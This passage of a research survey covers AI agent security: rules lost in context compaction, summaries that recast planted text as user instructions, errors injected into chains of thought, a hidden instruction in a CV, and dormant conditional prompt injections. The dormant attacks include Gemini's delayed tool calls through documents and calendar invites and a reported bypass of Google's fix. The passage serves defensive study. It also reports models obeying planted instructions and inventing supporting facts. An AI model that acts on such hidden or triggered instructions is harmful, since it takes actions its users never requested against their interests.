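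The model that writes the summary mattered more than the model that acts on it. GLM-5.1 broke rules in 7% of runs when it worked from its own summaries and in 53% when it worked from DeepSeek-V4's. The canary study also found that most of the protection came from the model at the write step. The violation rate rose by 50 percentage points for company rules, such as a spending limit, but by only 6 for rules against things that models tend to refuse anyway, such as revealing secrets. The buyer's approval rule is the more vulnerable kind. However, the losses depend on the word limit, and Chen deliberately used tight ones. In summaries of 300 words, 88% of rules survived, compared with 23% in summaries of 15 words.

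### Repeated compaction

A session that lasts for days goes through compaction many times. In *The Compaction Cliff in Long-Running AI Agent Memory*, Zerhoudi, Mitrović and Granitzer (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 repeatedly compress the instruction files of 20 real agents, aiming to halve their length each time. They instructed the model in the prompt to keep every safety rule word for word, but it kept 53% of the rules after one round and 10% after five.

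If every round had kept 53% of what remained, only about 4% would have been left after five, so the rules that survive the first round seem to be somewhat easier to retain than the rest. The scoring may also exaggerate the losses, because the researchers cut off any output over the length limit, which would have removed rules that the model had kept near the end.

Salle and colleagues found a slower decline in working agents. The first summary omitted an average of 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth omitted 1.93, and the thirtieth omitted 2.65. Once a summary omits a rule, the next summariser cannot restore it unless somebody repeats it.

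### Planted text in the user's place

Compaction can also give planted text more authority than it had when it arrived. Fei, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction*, recorded 1,108 automatic compactions in Claude Code and Codex, and every time the software put the summary in the position of a user message. Dabirsiaghi (2026), in *Compaction Laundering*, found that planted text looked like a user instruction after compaction 87–100% of the time in five coding agents that merge all messages into plain text before summarising. This never happened in four agents that keep each message's role in a separate field.

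When a defence relies on the user's request, treating a summary as the user's words undermines it. Progent, for example, works out which actions the request calls for and blocks the rest. In one of Fei and colleagues' tests, a user asked a banking agent about spending in March, and the agent read a transaction record containing a planted instruction to pay the attacker. Progent blocked the payment, but the summary then listed it as unfinished work. At the next request, Progent treated the summary as the user's words and permitted a transfer to the attacker's account. Progent normally sets its permissions once per session, but the researchers had it set them for each request because the agent otherwise completed only 12% of later tasks.

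The strongest summarisers tested usually flagged planted instructions but rarely flagged false data. In another test, the user had stated the correct account for the rent, and a planted notice gave the attacker's instead. When the user asked the agent to pay, permissions derived from the summary allowed payment to the attacker's account in 91% of cases when one model set the permissions and 59% when another did. Permissions derived from the user's own messages never allowed payment to that account.

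Fei and colleagues prove that better summaries can't fully solve this. Take any system that sees only text, with no separate record of who wrote which part. Let p_L be the probability that it accepts a value, such as an account number, when a legitimate source wrote the record containing it, and p_A the probability when an attacker did. Then

p_L − p_A ≤ TV(P_L, P_A)

P_L and P_A are the probability distributions of the text the system reads in the two cases. The total variation distance, TV, measures how much they differ, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). If an attacker's record looks exactly like a legitimate one, the distance is 0 and the system accepts both equally often. A planted command usually stands out because suppliers have no honest reason to command the buyer's software, but a false certificate claim can look just like a true one.

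### Attacks on what the summariser omits

An attacker can also try to get a legitimate rule removed. Chen tried this by placing hostile text in material the agent read, to bias the summariser against keeping the rule. With a basic version, violations occurred in 28% of runs across the seven models, slightly fewer than the 30% with ordinary compaction. Chen then tried several versions on three models and reported the most effective one for each model. The first column of this table comes from a separate experiment on the same five company rules, with 15 runs per model.

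| Model | Ordinary compaction | Most effective attack |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | 93% | 100% |
| GLM-5.1 | 7% | 85% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 47% | 65% |

The attack made the most difference to GLM-5.1, whose summaries had been the safest. DeepSeek-V4's summaries already dropped almost all the rules without it. The rise from 0% to 65% that Chen emphasises for Claude compares the basic attack with the best one, and the increase over ordinary compaction is much smaller. Choosing the best of several attacks after seeing the results also raises the figures somewhat. Even so, the GLM-5.1 result means that a summariser's good record on ordinary sessions is weak evidence that it will keep the rules under attack.

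### Keeping restrictions outside the summary

One remedy is to store the rules separately instead of relying on the summariser to preserve them. Wang and colleagues first asked the summariser more explicitly to keep the constraints, which raised retention on chat histories from 1.3% to 24.8% for one model and from 3.3% to 37.6% for another. They then had a small model read each user message as it arrived and copy any lasting restriction into a list, which the software appended to the summary after compaction. This method retained 90–95% of the constraints, and compliance rose from about 54% to 93–96%.

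Chen's version, called Constraint Pinning, reinserts the exact wording of the rules after each compaction, which adds about 47 tokens. Violations fell to zero for all seven models, both in ordinary compaction and under the basic attacks, and the agents still completed 99% of permitted actions. Operators can protect their own permanent rules in the same way by putting them in the system message (the developer's standing instructions), if the software exempts that message from compaction.

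A separate list helps only if the software recognises a rule as a rule. Zerhoudi and colleagues sort text by type before compaction and keep rules unchanged, which preserved 96% of them over five rounds. But GPT-5.4-mini recognised only 62% of the rules phrased as plain facts, such as a patient's allergy to penicillin. Asking the model what could go wrong if the sentence were missing raised this to 90%. The agent must also obey the list, and the 13 inbox sessions with deletions after a reminder show that it may not. When Chen added a fake message from the operator that cancelled the pinned rules, violations rose from 0% to 17%, and a warning against such messages reduced them only to 10%.

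Wang and colleagues extract the list of rules only from user messages, so a rule planted in a brochure should not get onto the list. But if the buyer pastes the brochure into the chat, its text counts as the buyer's message. An extractor that also read documents could store a planted rule permanently and restore it after every compaction.

Storing the good rules separately does not remove bad material from the summary. With a list, the purchasing assistant would still show the buyer the draft, but the draft would recommend Supplier B based on a false certificate. Fei and colleagues' stricter design has the same limit. It sets permissions from the user's original messages, which the software carries past compaction unchanged, and no attack succeeded in 40 attempts. But when the user leaves a detail to be filled in from a document, the system still has to decide whether to trust that document.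 The buyer never said which suppliers were certified, so nothing on the list contradicts the brochure. To catch the false claim, someone would have to compare the summary with the history it summarizes and then check the certificate.

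## How a false early step affects later reasoning

A single model call has steps too, because models usually work through a problem in writing before they answer. Researchers call this written reasoning a chain of thought, and models trained to produce long ones reasoning models. When the purchasing assistant drafts a recommendation, it may list prices, add them up and compare the totals. A mistake in an early line can affect the recommendation, much as a bad note can.

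### Why an error carries forward

Suppose a model receives a question q, writes the steps r₁ to r_T and then gives an answer a. The probability of the whole output is

P(r₁, …, r_T, a | q) = P(r₁ | q) × P(r₂ | q, r₁) × … × P(a | q, r₁, …, r_T)

Each step depends on everything before it. If the first step, r₁, is false, the model picks the next step, r₂, as a likely continuation of text that includes r₁, and the most likely continuation usually agrees with r₁. But every step also depends on the question, q, so the model can return to the question in a later step and correct the error.

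In an invented example, a buyer needs 12 pumps. Supplier A charges €4,350 per pump with seals. Supplier B charges €4,180 per pump without seals, and its seals actually cost €240 per pump.

| | Correct | Slip in the sum | False price in the brochure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seal price the model reads | €240 | €240 | €140 |
| Supplier B, per pump | 4,180 + 240 = 4,420 | 4,180 + 240 = 4,320 | 4,180 + 140 = 4,320 |
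| Supplier B, 12 pumps | €53,040 | €51,840 | €51,840 |
| Supplier A, 12 pumps | €52,200 | €52,200 | €52,200 |
| Recommendation | A, by €840 | B, by €360 | B, by €360 |

Both errors lead to the same wrong total, and all the arithmetic after them is correct. The slip is a faulty inference. The model has the right numbers, so it can find the mistake by adding them again. The false price is a false premise supplied as data. Repeating the sum still gives €4,320, so the model can detect this error only if it has something to compare the price with, such as an old invoice. Almost all the experiments below test faulty inferences.

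Models also make such errors without an attack. *Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) studies a small reasoning model on competition maths problems. The model's errors often began early and grew through steps that each made sense locally, though it could sometimes still reach the right answer from the point where the error began.

### Slipping errors into the working

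*Stepwise Reasoning Disruption Attack of LLMs* (Peng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced the best-known test, Stepwise rEasoning Error Disruption (SEED). Its attacker is a company that resells access to a model and can insert text into the model's reasoning. A supplier who controls only a brochure cannot do this, so the results describe how errors spread once they are in the reasoning, not how an outsider gets them there.

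The SEED experiments used four models and 500 questions from each of four datasets. The target model received the opening steps of a solution and had to finish it. In one version, SEED-S, a helper model changed a few digits or words in the last of those steps. In the other, SEED-P, the steps came from the solution to a slightly different problem, with that problem's answer placed in front. The table shows the share of originally correct answers that became wrong (the attack success rate) for two of the datasets, when the models had no worked examples.

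| Model | Maths, SEED-S | Maths, SEED-P | Common sense, SEED-S | Common sense, SEED-P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 36.0% | 51.4% | 22.3% | 62.6% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 28.6% | 44.7% | 10.1% | 38.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 50.0% | 72.2% | 25.1% | 76.7% |
| GPT-4o | 21.5% | 28.6% | 8.1% | 60.5% |

SEED-S did less damage than SEED-P, probably because its one altered number contradicts the correct steps before it, while the steps SEED-P borrows are consistent with one another. The supplied steps made up about 60% of the solution, so the altered step in SEED-S came past the halfway point. SEED-P generally worked best when the supplied steps made up 40–60% of the solution. Peng and colleagues suspect that when more steps are supplied, the model spends more effort reviewing them and finds the inconsistency.

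The attacks were less likely to change a model's answer when the model could solve the problem unaided. In the maths test, SEED-P changed 28.6% of GPT-4o's correct answers and 64.1% of its wrong ones. Prompts asking the models to review their work lowered the attacks' success rates by no more than 10%. GPT-4o also rarely detected tampering when it judged its own finished maths solutions, flagging only 3.2% of those altered by SEED-S and 5.2% of those altered by SEED-P as coming from an attacked prompt.

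### Answers fixed before the reasoning

SEED-P borrows from the earlier preemptive-answer attack by Rongwu Xu, Zehan Qi and Wei Xu, which makes the model commit to an answer before it reasons. Either the model has to give its own answer first, or the attacker supplies a false one. The survey *Rethinking Reasoning* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) groups the preemptive-answer attack with SEED as error injection at the time of use, in contrast to reasoning errors that poisoned training builds into a model (see the section on trained triggers).

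Peng and colleagues compared both forms with a version of SEED-P adapted to the same conditions. These are GPT-4o's results, again without worked examples:

| What comes before the reasoning | Competition maths | Grade-school maths | Multiple-choice maths | Common sense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own answer | 24.9% | 21.2% | 47.3% | 10.9% |
| A false answer | 30.7% | 23.7% | 44.7% | 17.7% |
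| A false answer and borrowed steps | 32.6% | 29.5% | 48.2% | 51.2% |

In maths, most of the harm came from making GPT-4o answer before it reasoned. It had to guess, and the reasoning that followed often failed to correct the guess. A false answer from the attacker added at most six points. The borrowed steps mattered far more on common-sense questions, perhaps because no calculation would expose a plausible argument for the wrong option.

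A model may settle on an answer early even when nobody asks it to. In *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso trained simple classifiers on models' internal activity from just before the reasoning began, and concluded that instruction-tuned models have often determined their answer by then. A related experiment, *post hoc reasoning in chain of thought*, altered the internal activity of Gemma-2 9B to push it towards wrong answers, and the model sometimes invented false facts to support them.

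*The Last Word Often Wins* (Garcia, 2026) found early commitment in fewer than 5% of cases while models were writing their reasoning, so its frequency seems to vary with the model and task. The paper's main results concern models reading a finished chain of reasoning, and they make it harder to say which steps matter most. Corrupting the last third of a maths solution reduced a 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 97% to 21%. Once Garcia removed the closing line that stated the answer, the same kind of corruption reduced accuracy only from 96% to 92%, because the model had been copying the stated answer more than following the steps.

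Garcia then kept the reasoning correct and changed only the closing line. Models with 3 to 7 billion parameters repeated the wrong answer in that line in 63–100% of cases, compared with 30% for a 14-billion-parameter model and about 1% for a 32-billion-parameter one. *Process or Result?* (2025) reports that altered results near the end of a chain also led reasoning models to ignore correct steps, and that these small changes had more influence than changes to the chain's structure. If the purchasing assistant uses a small model, a note that ends "Supplier B is cheapest" could therefore override the correct prices above it.

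### How often reasoning models recover

The largest test of whether models recover from altered reasoning gave reassuring results. In *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026) took correct chains of thought from nine open reasoning models and cut them off 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the way through. They then applied one of seven changes, including a wrong step, a false mathematical fact, the start of an unrelated chain and a paraphrase, and had the same model finish the chain eight times. The test covered maths, science and logic problems and produced 2.9 million chains in all.

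A model counted as robust on a problem if at least five of its eight attempts reached the right answer. Most models scored close to perfect for every type of change. The smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, recovered least. The two strongest models stayed above 99% accuracy even after five wrong steps separated by the model's own reasoning.

Early changes did more harm than late ones. After an early error, the model has more steps left in which to detect it but less correct work to check it against. By the 90% mark, many chains probably already contain the right answer.

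These scores are close to a best case, because von Recum and colleagues used only problems that every model had solved. Some of the planted "errors" may also have been harmless. In their printed example, the supposedly wrong step sets 500 plus a two-digit number equal to 12 less than nine times that number, which matches the problem exactly.

Other experiments found much worse recovery, mostly with more false text or weaker models. In *How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) started models of 7 to 70 billion parameters on text that another run had produced. Some of the text came from wrong solutions to the right question, and some came from solutions to a slightly altered question. When models started from a complete solution of either type, accuracy was at most about half its normal level, even after the researchers added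 a sentence prompting the model to think again. An instruction to look for mistakes changed accuracy by between −5 and +2 percentage points. The complete solutions ended with a stated answer, so the closing-line effect that Garcia measured may explain part of the drop.

Yang and colleagues also tested recognising bad reasoning separately from recovering from it. When asked directly, the larger models nearly always recognised text that belonged to an unrelated question, but they usually failed to recover when the same text was placed in their own reasoning. The researchers read 30 failures of the 70-billion-parameter model that began with a short piece of such text, and in 28 the model had continued with the wrong subject. Wrong solutions to the right question were hard even to recognise, since a model must check every line or solve the problem again.

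In *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning*, Liao, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave models a first step that contained the entire solution with one number changed. They took a correct conclusion, removed the sentences that announced the answer, and changed the answer by 1 or 10 wherever it remained. Accuracy fell from 94.8% to 28.5% for one 7-billion-parameter model and from 71.4% to 37.0% for Qwen3-8B. This is strong evidence that models build on a nearly finished solution without rechecking it, but weaker evidence about the effect of an error in an ordinary opening line.

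Their benchmark, LaBoR, comes closer to that case. It contains 53 hard maths questions, each with a wrong opening that two smaller models had failed to recover from. Most of the eight models tested scored 3.7 to 11.4 percentage points lower than when they started afresh, a difference of only two to six questions, while the largest, Qwen3-235B, scored no lower.

An error in the first step can lower a small model's accuracy on the rest of a problem. Amjith, Dusad and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Improve Accuracy on Mathematical Tasks Using Flawed Thinking?*, trained Qwen3-4B on maths problems in two ways. With ordinary training, it solved 41% of problems from scratch and 19% when the first step contained an error. Training on flawed openings raised accuracy after an error to 24% and left accuracy from scratch unchanged. With 100 problems, each figure has a standard error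 of about four points, so the rise from 19% to 24% could be chance, but the drop from 41% to 19% is too large for that.

The model that finishes the reasoning seems to matter more than the one that starts it. When von Recum and colleagues gave altered chains from the 1.5-billion-parameter model to QwQ-32B, the stronger model was robust on 97.1% of problems. When the weaker model continued QwQ-32B's altered chains, it was robust on 67.1%, only slightly more than the 65.3% it achieved with its own. The canary relays had the opposite result, with the model at the write step providing most of the protection. However, the tasks differ in that a strong model can redo a sum from the question but can't tell from the question whether a summary has introduced an attacker's command.

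### Doubt and its cost

Recovery usually began with an expression of doubt, such as "wait". About 15% of sentences in von Recum and colleagues' unaltered chains expressed doubt, and this share rose sharply after a change before returning to normal within about five sentences. Paraphrasing a chain kept its content but removed the hesitations, leaving doubt in about 7% of sentences. It also lowered accuracy more consistently than any of the false or irrelevant insertions did. A model that paraphrases another model's reasoning may therefore make its errors harder to correct, although these studies did not test this across separate calls.

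Adding "Wait" after a change helped most when the model had started on an unrelated subject. In the logic problems, it raised robustness by 20.5 points for unrelated text placed 10% of the way through, but by only about one point for a wrong step or a false fact, which most models already handled well. To recover from a wrong step, most models wrote 9–32% more than in the original chain, and Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus wrote nearly five times as much.

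### Errors that appear to be the model's own

Models correct an error less readily when it appears in their own words. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, gave 14 non-reasoning models the same mistakes in two positions, once in the user's message and once in the model's own unfinished reply. The blind spot measures the difference:

blind spot = 1 − P(correct | own error) / P(correct | user's error)

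The blind spot is the proportional drop in a model's success rate when an error is its own rather than the user's. A model that reached the right answer after 80% of the user's errors and 20% of its own would have a blind spot of 1 − 0.2/0.8 = 75%. The average was 64.5%, and Claude Sonnet 4, tested separately, had 41.4%. The models therefore knew enough to correct many of the errors they failed to correct. Tsui attributes this to training examples, which rarely show a writer stopping to correct a mistake. Examples generated by reasoning models contain many such corrections. Appending "Wait" reduced the blind spot by 89.3%.

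Presenting mistakes as somebody else's helped much less when the models had made them naturally. In Tsui's tests, the models caught only 4.3–10.8% of these mistakes even with this change. The models probably don't know how to correct many real errors, whoever seems to have made them.

More recent models still repeat wrong answers from earlier in a conversation. *Pigeonholing* (Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro with wrong solutions already in the conversation, either as the user's suggestion or as the model's previous reply. Performance fell by up to 38% in maths and 40% in coding. The model had already failed the coding problems once, so the 40% figure applies to tasks near the limit of its ability. Performance fell by at least another 14% as the number of repeated mistakes rose from one to five.

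*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) uses the term self-conditioning for the tendency of past errors in a model's history to cause new ones. Asking the model to verify its work did not fully remove the effect, but keeping only the most recent turns helped. That remedy suits tasks that don't depend on earlier turns. In other tasks, it would also remove information the model needs, such as a restriction a buyer gave that morning. According to *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), earlier work found self-conditioning in models of every size tested, but letting the model reason before each answer removed it. More reasoning helps here because the model can recompute each step from information it still has.

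### Job applications with a hidden instruction

Careful reasoning gives less protection when the planted text is an instruction. In *Trojan Horses in Recruiting*, Wirth (2026) compared the standard and reasoning versions of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model as recruitment assistants. Each read a job description for a data scientist and three invented CVs. Without hidden text, both recommended the best candidate, who had a doctorate and the right technical skills. Wirth then hid an instruction in the CV of the weakest candidate, a supermarket cashier with a business degree, telling the model to choose that person.

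Both the standard model and the reasoning model obeyed. The standard model invented experience with Python, which a recruiter could catch by checking the CV. The reasoning model planned how to present the candidate, then argued mainly that a native German speaker would fit in well at an office in Mannheim. A recruiter would find this argument harder to reject because it relied on true details.

In a second attack, the hidden text contained instructions to make several absurd arguments, including that a mediocre grade was a strength. The standard model used most of them but left out the grade argument. The reasoning model also included that argument, but it revealed the manipulation by writing in its letter that a weakness had been "reframed as" a strength.

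Wirth reports no success rates, and one pair of models on one task cannot show which type is safer in general. But the case shows that a model can reason well and still do what the attacker wants. Von Recum and colleagues tested whether models could find the first mistake in a piece of reasoning. On logical deduction, the reasoning version of Qwen3-30B scored 76.8% and the standard version scored 57.2%. Being able to find mistakes helps little if the model has accepted the hidden instruction as part of its task, because the steps that follow can be consistent with it. The plan was visible in the reasoning, so a person or monitor reading it could have caught the attack before the letter went out.

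### Premises the model cannot check

Even the false facts in these experiments are mostly checkable. Von Recum and colleagues inserted false mathematical statements, which a model can test against the problem or its own knowledge. Peng and Yang and their colleagues used altered questions, but the original question remained available to the model. Wirth tested an instruction rather than a false claim, and the genuine CVs and job description were available for comparison.

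High recovery rates in maths therefore don't apply to a brochure that claims a certificate the pumps lack. Singh and Pawar's financial pipeline is a closer comparison, because its reviewer had no access to the source documents and passed on 92% of the false figures it received. Without those documents, a stronger reasoner could catch a false figure that contradicted another part of the report, but not one that was consistent with the rest of it.

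More reasoning can still help if it leads the model to look for missing evidence. With the false seal price, the assistant could notice that a €360 difference depends entirely on one line in Supplier B's brochure, then search for an old invoice or ask the buyer to confirm the price. A separate program or model can also do the checking (see the section on re-checking intermediate steps), but it too needs evidence that didn't come from the supplier.

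## Instructions that wait for a condition within a session

The instruction that Wirth hid in a CV took effect in the reply the model was already writing. An attacker can instead plant an instruction that applies only if something happens later in the conversation. The assistant reads it, finishes the user's task as normal and keeps the text in its conversation history, which the software sends to the model again with every new message. Nothing has to reach a memory file or a database, but the instruction lasts only as long as the session. (The next section covers instructions that outlast it.)

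### The parts of a dormant instruction

Szczepaniak, Feldman and colleagues (2026), in *Defusing Explosive Prompts*, divide a dormant instruction into four parts. The trigger is the event that activates it, and the goal is the action the attacker wants. A condition word such as "if" or "when" joins the two. An optional pretext gives the model a reason to comply.

Under their definition, the agent must handle the request that brings in the planted text with the same tool calls it would have made without that text. When a later request contains the trigger, the agent must make the attacker's calls. This is stricter than the Sleeper Attack definition, which requires only that the goal remain unmet in the first interaction.

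*Fortifying the Agentic Web* (2025) defines the trigger as a yes-or-no function of what the system has stored (M), its surroundings (E) and the time (T).

τ(M, E, T) ∈ {0, 1}

In ordinary malicious software, code would compute τ and give the same answer every time. With a dormant instruction, the model determines whether the condition holds as it reads the conversation, so it may act too early, miss the trigger or respond to something that only resembles it. The model also runs only when something calls it, so a trigger date can pass without any effect until somebody sends the next message.

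The kinds of trigger differ in what the model has to know:

| Trigger | In the purchasing assistant | What the model must be able to see |
|---|---|---|
| Phrase | The buyer writes "thanks" | The buyer's message |
| Task | The buyer asks for a supplier comparison | The request, or the tools in use |
| Identity | The head of purchasing is using the assistant | The user's name or role |
| Date | The annual contract is up for renewal | Today's date |

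Szczepaniak and colleagues tested phrases and some task-related cues as triggers. They say the same mechanism could also allow identity and date triggers, but they leave those for later work.

### What an attacker gains by waiting

A supplier who plants instructions in an online brochure doesn't know who will read it. A condition can make the instructions take effect at only one firm, or only once confidential prices are in the conversation. Fewer people then notice anything odd or report it.

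Waiting also hides the attack during the first turn. A cautious buyer is most likely to check the work just after the assistant has read a stranger's document, when the work is still correct. If a defence ran the request twice, with and without the document, the tool calls would be the same both times.

The attacker can also choose a moment when the user has stopped paying attention. A user who types "thanks" is usually finished and may not read the reply. Because the user's message comes just before the harmful action, the model or its safeguards may mistake the action for something the user wanted.

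In exchange, the attacker accepts more ways to fail:

P(success) = P(text still in context) × P(trigger occurs) × P(agent acts, given the trigger)

The user may close the session without supplying the trigger, and compaction may drop the planted text before then (or, as the compaction experiments showed, restate it as the user's wish). Most published tests ensure that the trigger arrives and the planted text survives by scripting the trigger and keeping the session short. Their success rates therefore estimate only how often the model follows the planted instruction once both conditions are met.

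### Delayed tool use in Gemini

Johann Rehberger, a security researcher who had tested Google's assistant when it was still called Bard, first described delayed tool invocation in 2024 in *Google Gemini*, on the blog Embrace The Red. Gemini generally refuses to use some sensitive tools while it is processing untrusted data. An instruction that waits for a condition delays the tool call until the next turn, when the newest message comes from the user.

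Embrace The Red's *Hacking Gemini's Memory with Prompt Injection and Delayed Tool Invocation* describes how Rehberger used delayed tool invocation against Gemini's long-term memory in late 2024. A user uploaded a document about Albert Einstein and asked for a summary. Hidden text in the document led Gemini to include a conditional instruction in the summary and end with a question that invited a one-word answer. When the user gave one, Gemini stored false facts about the user, including an age of 102. Rehberger attributes this to Gemini treating the reply as a direct request to use the memory tool.

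A user who read the summary closely could see the instruction, and Gemini displayed a notice when it updated its memory. Google rated both the likelihood and the impact as low. According to Slashdot's *New Hack Uses Prompt Injection To Corrupt Gemini's Long-Term Memory*, the company told Ars Technica that an attacker would first have to trick the user into summarising a malicious document, and that Gemini's memory had only a limited effect. Rehberger replied that the effect on an individual user could still be significant, and recommended that Gemini ask for confirmation before any sensitive tool call once untrusted text had entered the conversation.

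The argument about low impact depended on which tool the attack used. *Invitation Is All You Need!* (Nassi, Cohen and Yair, 2025) applied the same delay to tools with physical effects, using text planted in the titles of calendar invitations. When a user asked Gemini about upcoming events and then thanked it, Gemini opened a window in the user's home, switched on the boiler or joined a Zoom meeting that streamed the user's video to the attacker.

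The attack worked even though Gemini's calendar agent could not call the separate agent that handles home devices. Only a central model, the orchestrator, can start either agent, but it reads whatever the calendar agent returns. The planted title entered the orchestrator's context that way, and at the next turn the orchestrator itself started the home agent. Nassi and colleagues describe 14 attack scenarios and demonstrated most of them on their own accounts. They give no success rates, so the demonstrations show that the attacks can work but not how often.

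Nassi and colleagues reported the attacks to Google on 22 February 2025. In a statement printed with the paper, Google called the techniques "theoretical" but described a high-priority effort to block them. It required user confirmation for more sensitive actions, tightened its handling of links and added classifiers to filter hostile instructions out of documents. It then tested the fixes against the original attacks and many variations of them. Google's *Mitigating prompt injection attacks with a layered defense strategy* (2025) also describes placing reminders around untrusted content to keep the model on the user's task, and notifying users when Google has blocked something. According to Nassi and colleagues, these defences were either missing or ineffective during their tests.

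After the fixes, Gemini refused every time a researcher at the security company SafeBreach retried the known technique, according to the company's *Gemini's Secret Affair* (2026). The researcher inferred that a new check compared the user's last message with Gemini's last output to see whether a "yes" made sense as permission. They then found ways to make that output contain a request for permission that the user did not take in, and the harmful tool calls worked again. SafeBreach reported this bypass in August 2025, and Google confirmed in November that improvements to its classifier had blocked it.

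If the researcher's inference is right, the check failed because it relied only on text, which could not show what the user had understood. A confirmation box that names the action and is displayed by the application itself would be harder to exploit with planted text. Google later wrote that indirect prompt injection is not a problem that one can "solve" and move on from.

### A first attempt to measure the problem

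Atta, Bhatt and colleagues (2025) reported early measurements in *Logic-layer Prompt Control Injection (LPCI)*. The term refers to hostile text that enters through memory, retrieved documents or tool outputs and activates later. They ran about 1,700 tests on five models. ChatGPT carried out the planted instruction least often, in 15.1% of its tests, and Gemini 2.5 Pro most often, in 70.8%.

These figures show little about the effect of delay. The tests combined delayed triggers with encoded text, false claims about the user's role, poisoned documents and fake tools, and the published rates don't separate them. The tests also lacked an immediate version of each attack for comparison, so a model that failed half of them might have failed just as many without the delay.

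The reporting is also careless. The abstract gives a maximum success rate of 49%, but the results include a rate of 70.8%, based on only 96 tests. Atta and colleagues state that 43% of all test cases succeeded, but that figure is the unweighted average of the five models' rates. Counting the cases gives 646 of 1,701, or 38%.

Ching-Yu Kao's *The Hidden Threat of Dormant Injections in Long-Term LLM Agents* (Fraunhofer IIS) describes preliminary experiments on financial agents in which dormant instructions reliably affected later decisions. Many defences detected the instructions only after the agent had taken a risky action. Kao gives no figures.

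### The same goal, immediate and conditional

Szczepaniak and colleagues made the missing comparison with 896 matched pairs of attacks, each containing an immediate and a conditional version of the same instruction. The harmful goal, the document containing the instruction, the agent and its tools were the same for both versions. The scenarios came from AgentDojo, the benchmark on which GPT-5.4 had resisted every attack.

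Every test had two turns. In the first, the user gave the agent a harmless task, such as summarising emails, that made it read the document with the planted text. In the second, the user sent a harmless message containing the trigger. An attack counted as successful if the agent made the tool call that matched the attacker's goal, such as a money transfer, and the simulated bank or mailbox carried it out. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded. A few conditional attacks succeeded in both turns, so the last two columns can add up to more than the total.

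| Model | Immediate | Conditional | Conditional, first turn | Conditional, second turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.20 (non-reasoning) | 0.0 | 34.2 | 0.3 | 33.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.1 | 26.1 | 0.0 | 26.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.0 | 19.4 | 2.6 | 17.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 13.4 | 18.6 | 10.3 | 12.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.0 | 13.1 | 0.2 | 12.8 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.0 | 2.1 | 0.0 | 2.1 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.0 | 2.1 | 0.1 | 2.0 |
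| Mean | 2.4 | 16.5 | | |

The extra turn alone doesn't explain why the conditional version did better than the immediate one. To test this, Szczepaniak and colleagues gave the immediate version the same second turn, with the same user message, and counted success in either turn. No model acted on an immediate instruction in the second turn.

Most of the conditional instructions that worked stayed dormant until the trigger. Nearly all of Grok-4.20's successes came only after the trigger. With Llama-3.1-8B, however, the instruction stayed dormant through the first turn in fewer than half of the successes. That model often ignored the condition and acted at once, so much of its 18.6% success rate reflects ordinary prompt injection.

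Szczepaniak and colleagues attribute the whole difference within each pair to the separation in time, but the two versions also differ in wording. A bare command in an email looks like an attack, while a sentence about what to do when the user says thanks may look more like a setting or a house rule. The experiment can't distinguish a model that resists delayed action poorly from one that fails to recognise a conditional sentence as hostile. The second message also always contained the trigger, so the results don't show how often a model would follow a dormant instruction after an unrelated message.

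The gap depends heavily on how often models follow the immediate version. In a separate test with 2,002 pairs and a different set-up, Llama-3.3-70B followed 18.7% of the immediate instructions and 27.5% of the conditional ones. The closely related Llama-3.1-70B had followed 0.1% and 26.1%. The conditional rates are almost the same, but the advantage of conditional instructions shrinks from 26 points to 9. The near-zero rates for immediate instructions may therefore reflect the particular commands and set-up as much as the models.

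Szczepaniak and colleagues also conclude that conditional wording helps attackers most against more capable and better-protected models. The two Qwen models don't fit this pattern well. Like Grok-4.20, they refused every immediate instruction, but they also refused nearly all the conditional ones, often pointing out that the text looked like phishing. The range of goals a model acted on didn't follow capability either. Grok-4.20 acted on all nine kinds, at rates from 16% for deleting emails and files to 64% for making unwanted bookings, but the small Llama-3.1-8B acted on seven. These results suggest that training matters more than size.

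The reported margins of error, about three points either way for Grok-4.20, are probably too small, because many of the 896 attacks are close variants of one another. A program assembled them from 32 sentence patterns, 24 triggers and 104 goals. Most of the models are also old, but Li and colleagues saw a similar jump with the newer GPT-5.4 when they passed it planted instructions through stored state.

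### Which triggers worked

Closing phrases such as "thanks" and "bye" were by far the most effective triggers. On Grok-4.20 they succeeded in 59.6% of attacks, compared with 19.3% for task-related cues and 2.3% for what Szczepaniak and colleagues call meta references, which seem to be properties of the message itself, such as containing a number. The figures for Llama-3.1-70B were 40.4%, 20.6% and 0.0%, and for GPT-4.1 they were 24.6%, 5.3% and 1.5%. The ranking was the same on every model except Qwen2.5-72B, where task-related cues did slightly better than closing phrases (2.9% against 2.1%).

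Szczepaniak and colleagues link this result to the user's low attention at the end of a conversation. Inattention would help an attacker in real use, but it can't explain these rates, because no person was watching. A likelier reason is that "thanks" gives the agent nothing else to do, whereas a request for another summary gives it a task that competes with the planted instruction. A short, familiar phrase is also easy for a model to recognise, while checking every message for a number is an odd thing to remember.

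Closing phrases are common, but many users never type them. If a quarter of sessions included one, and the planted text was still in context, Grok-4.20's 59.6% rate would fall to about 15% of all sessions. The one-quarter share is hypothetical, because none of these studies measured how often users thank an agent. An attacker can make a trigger more likely to occur by listing several everyday replies, or by getting the assistant to ask a question, as Rehberger did.

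### Trials on nine products

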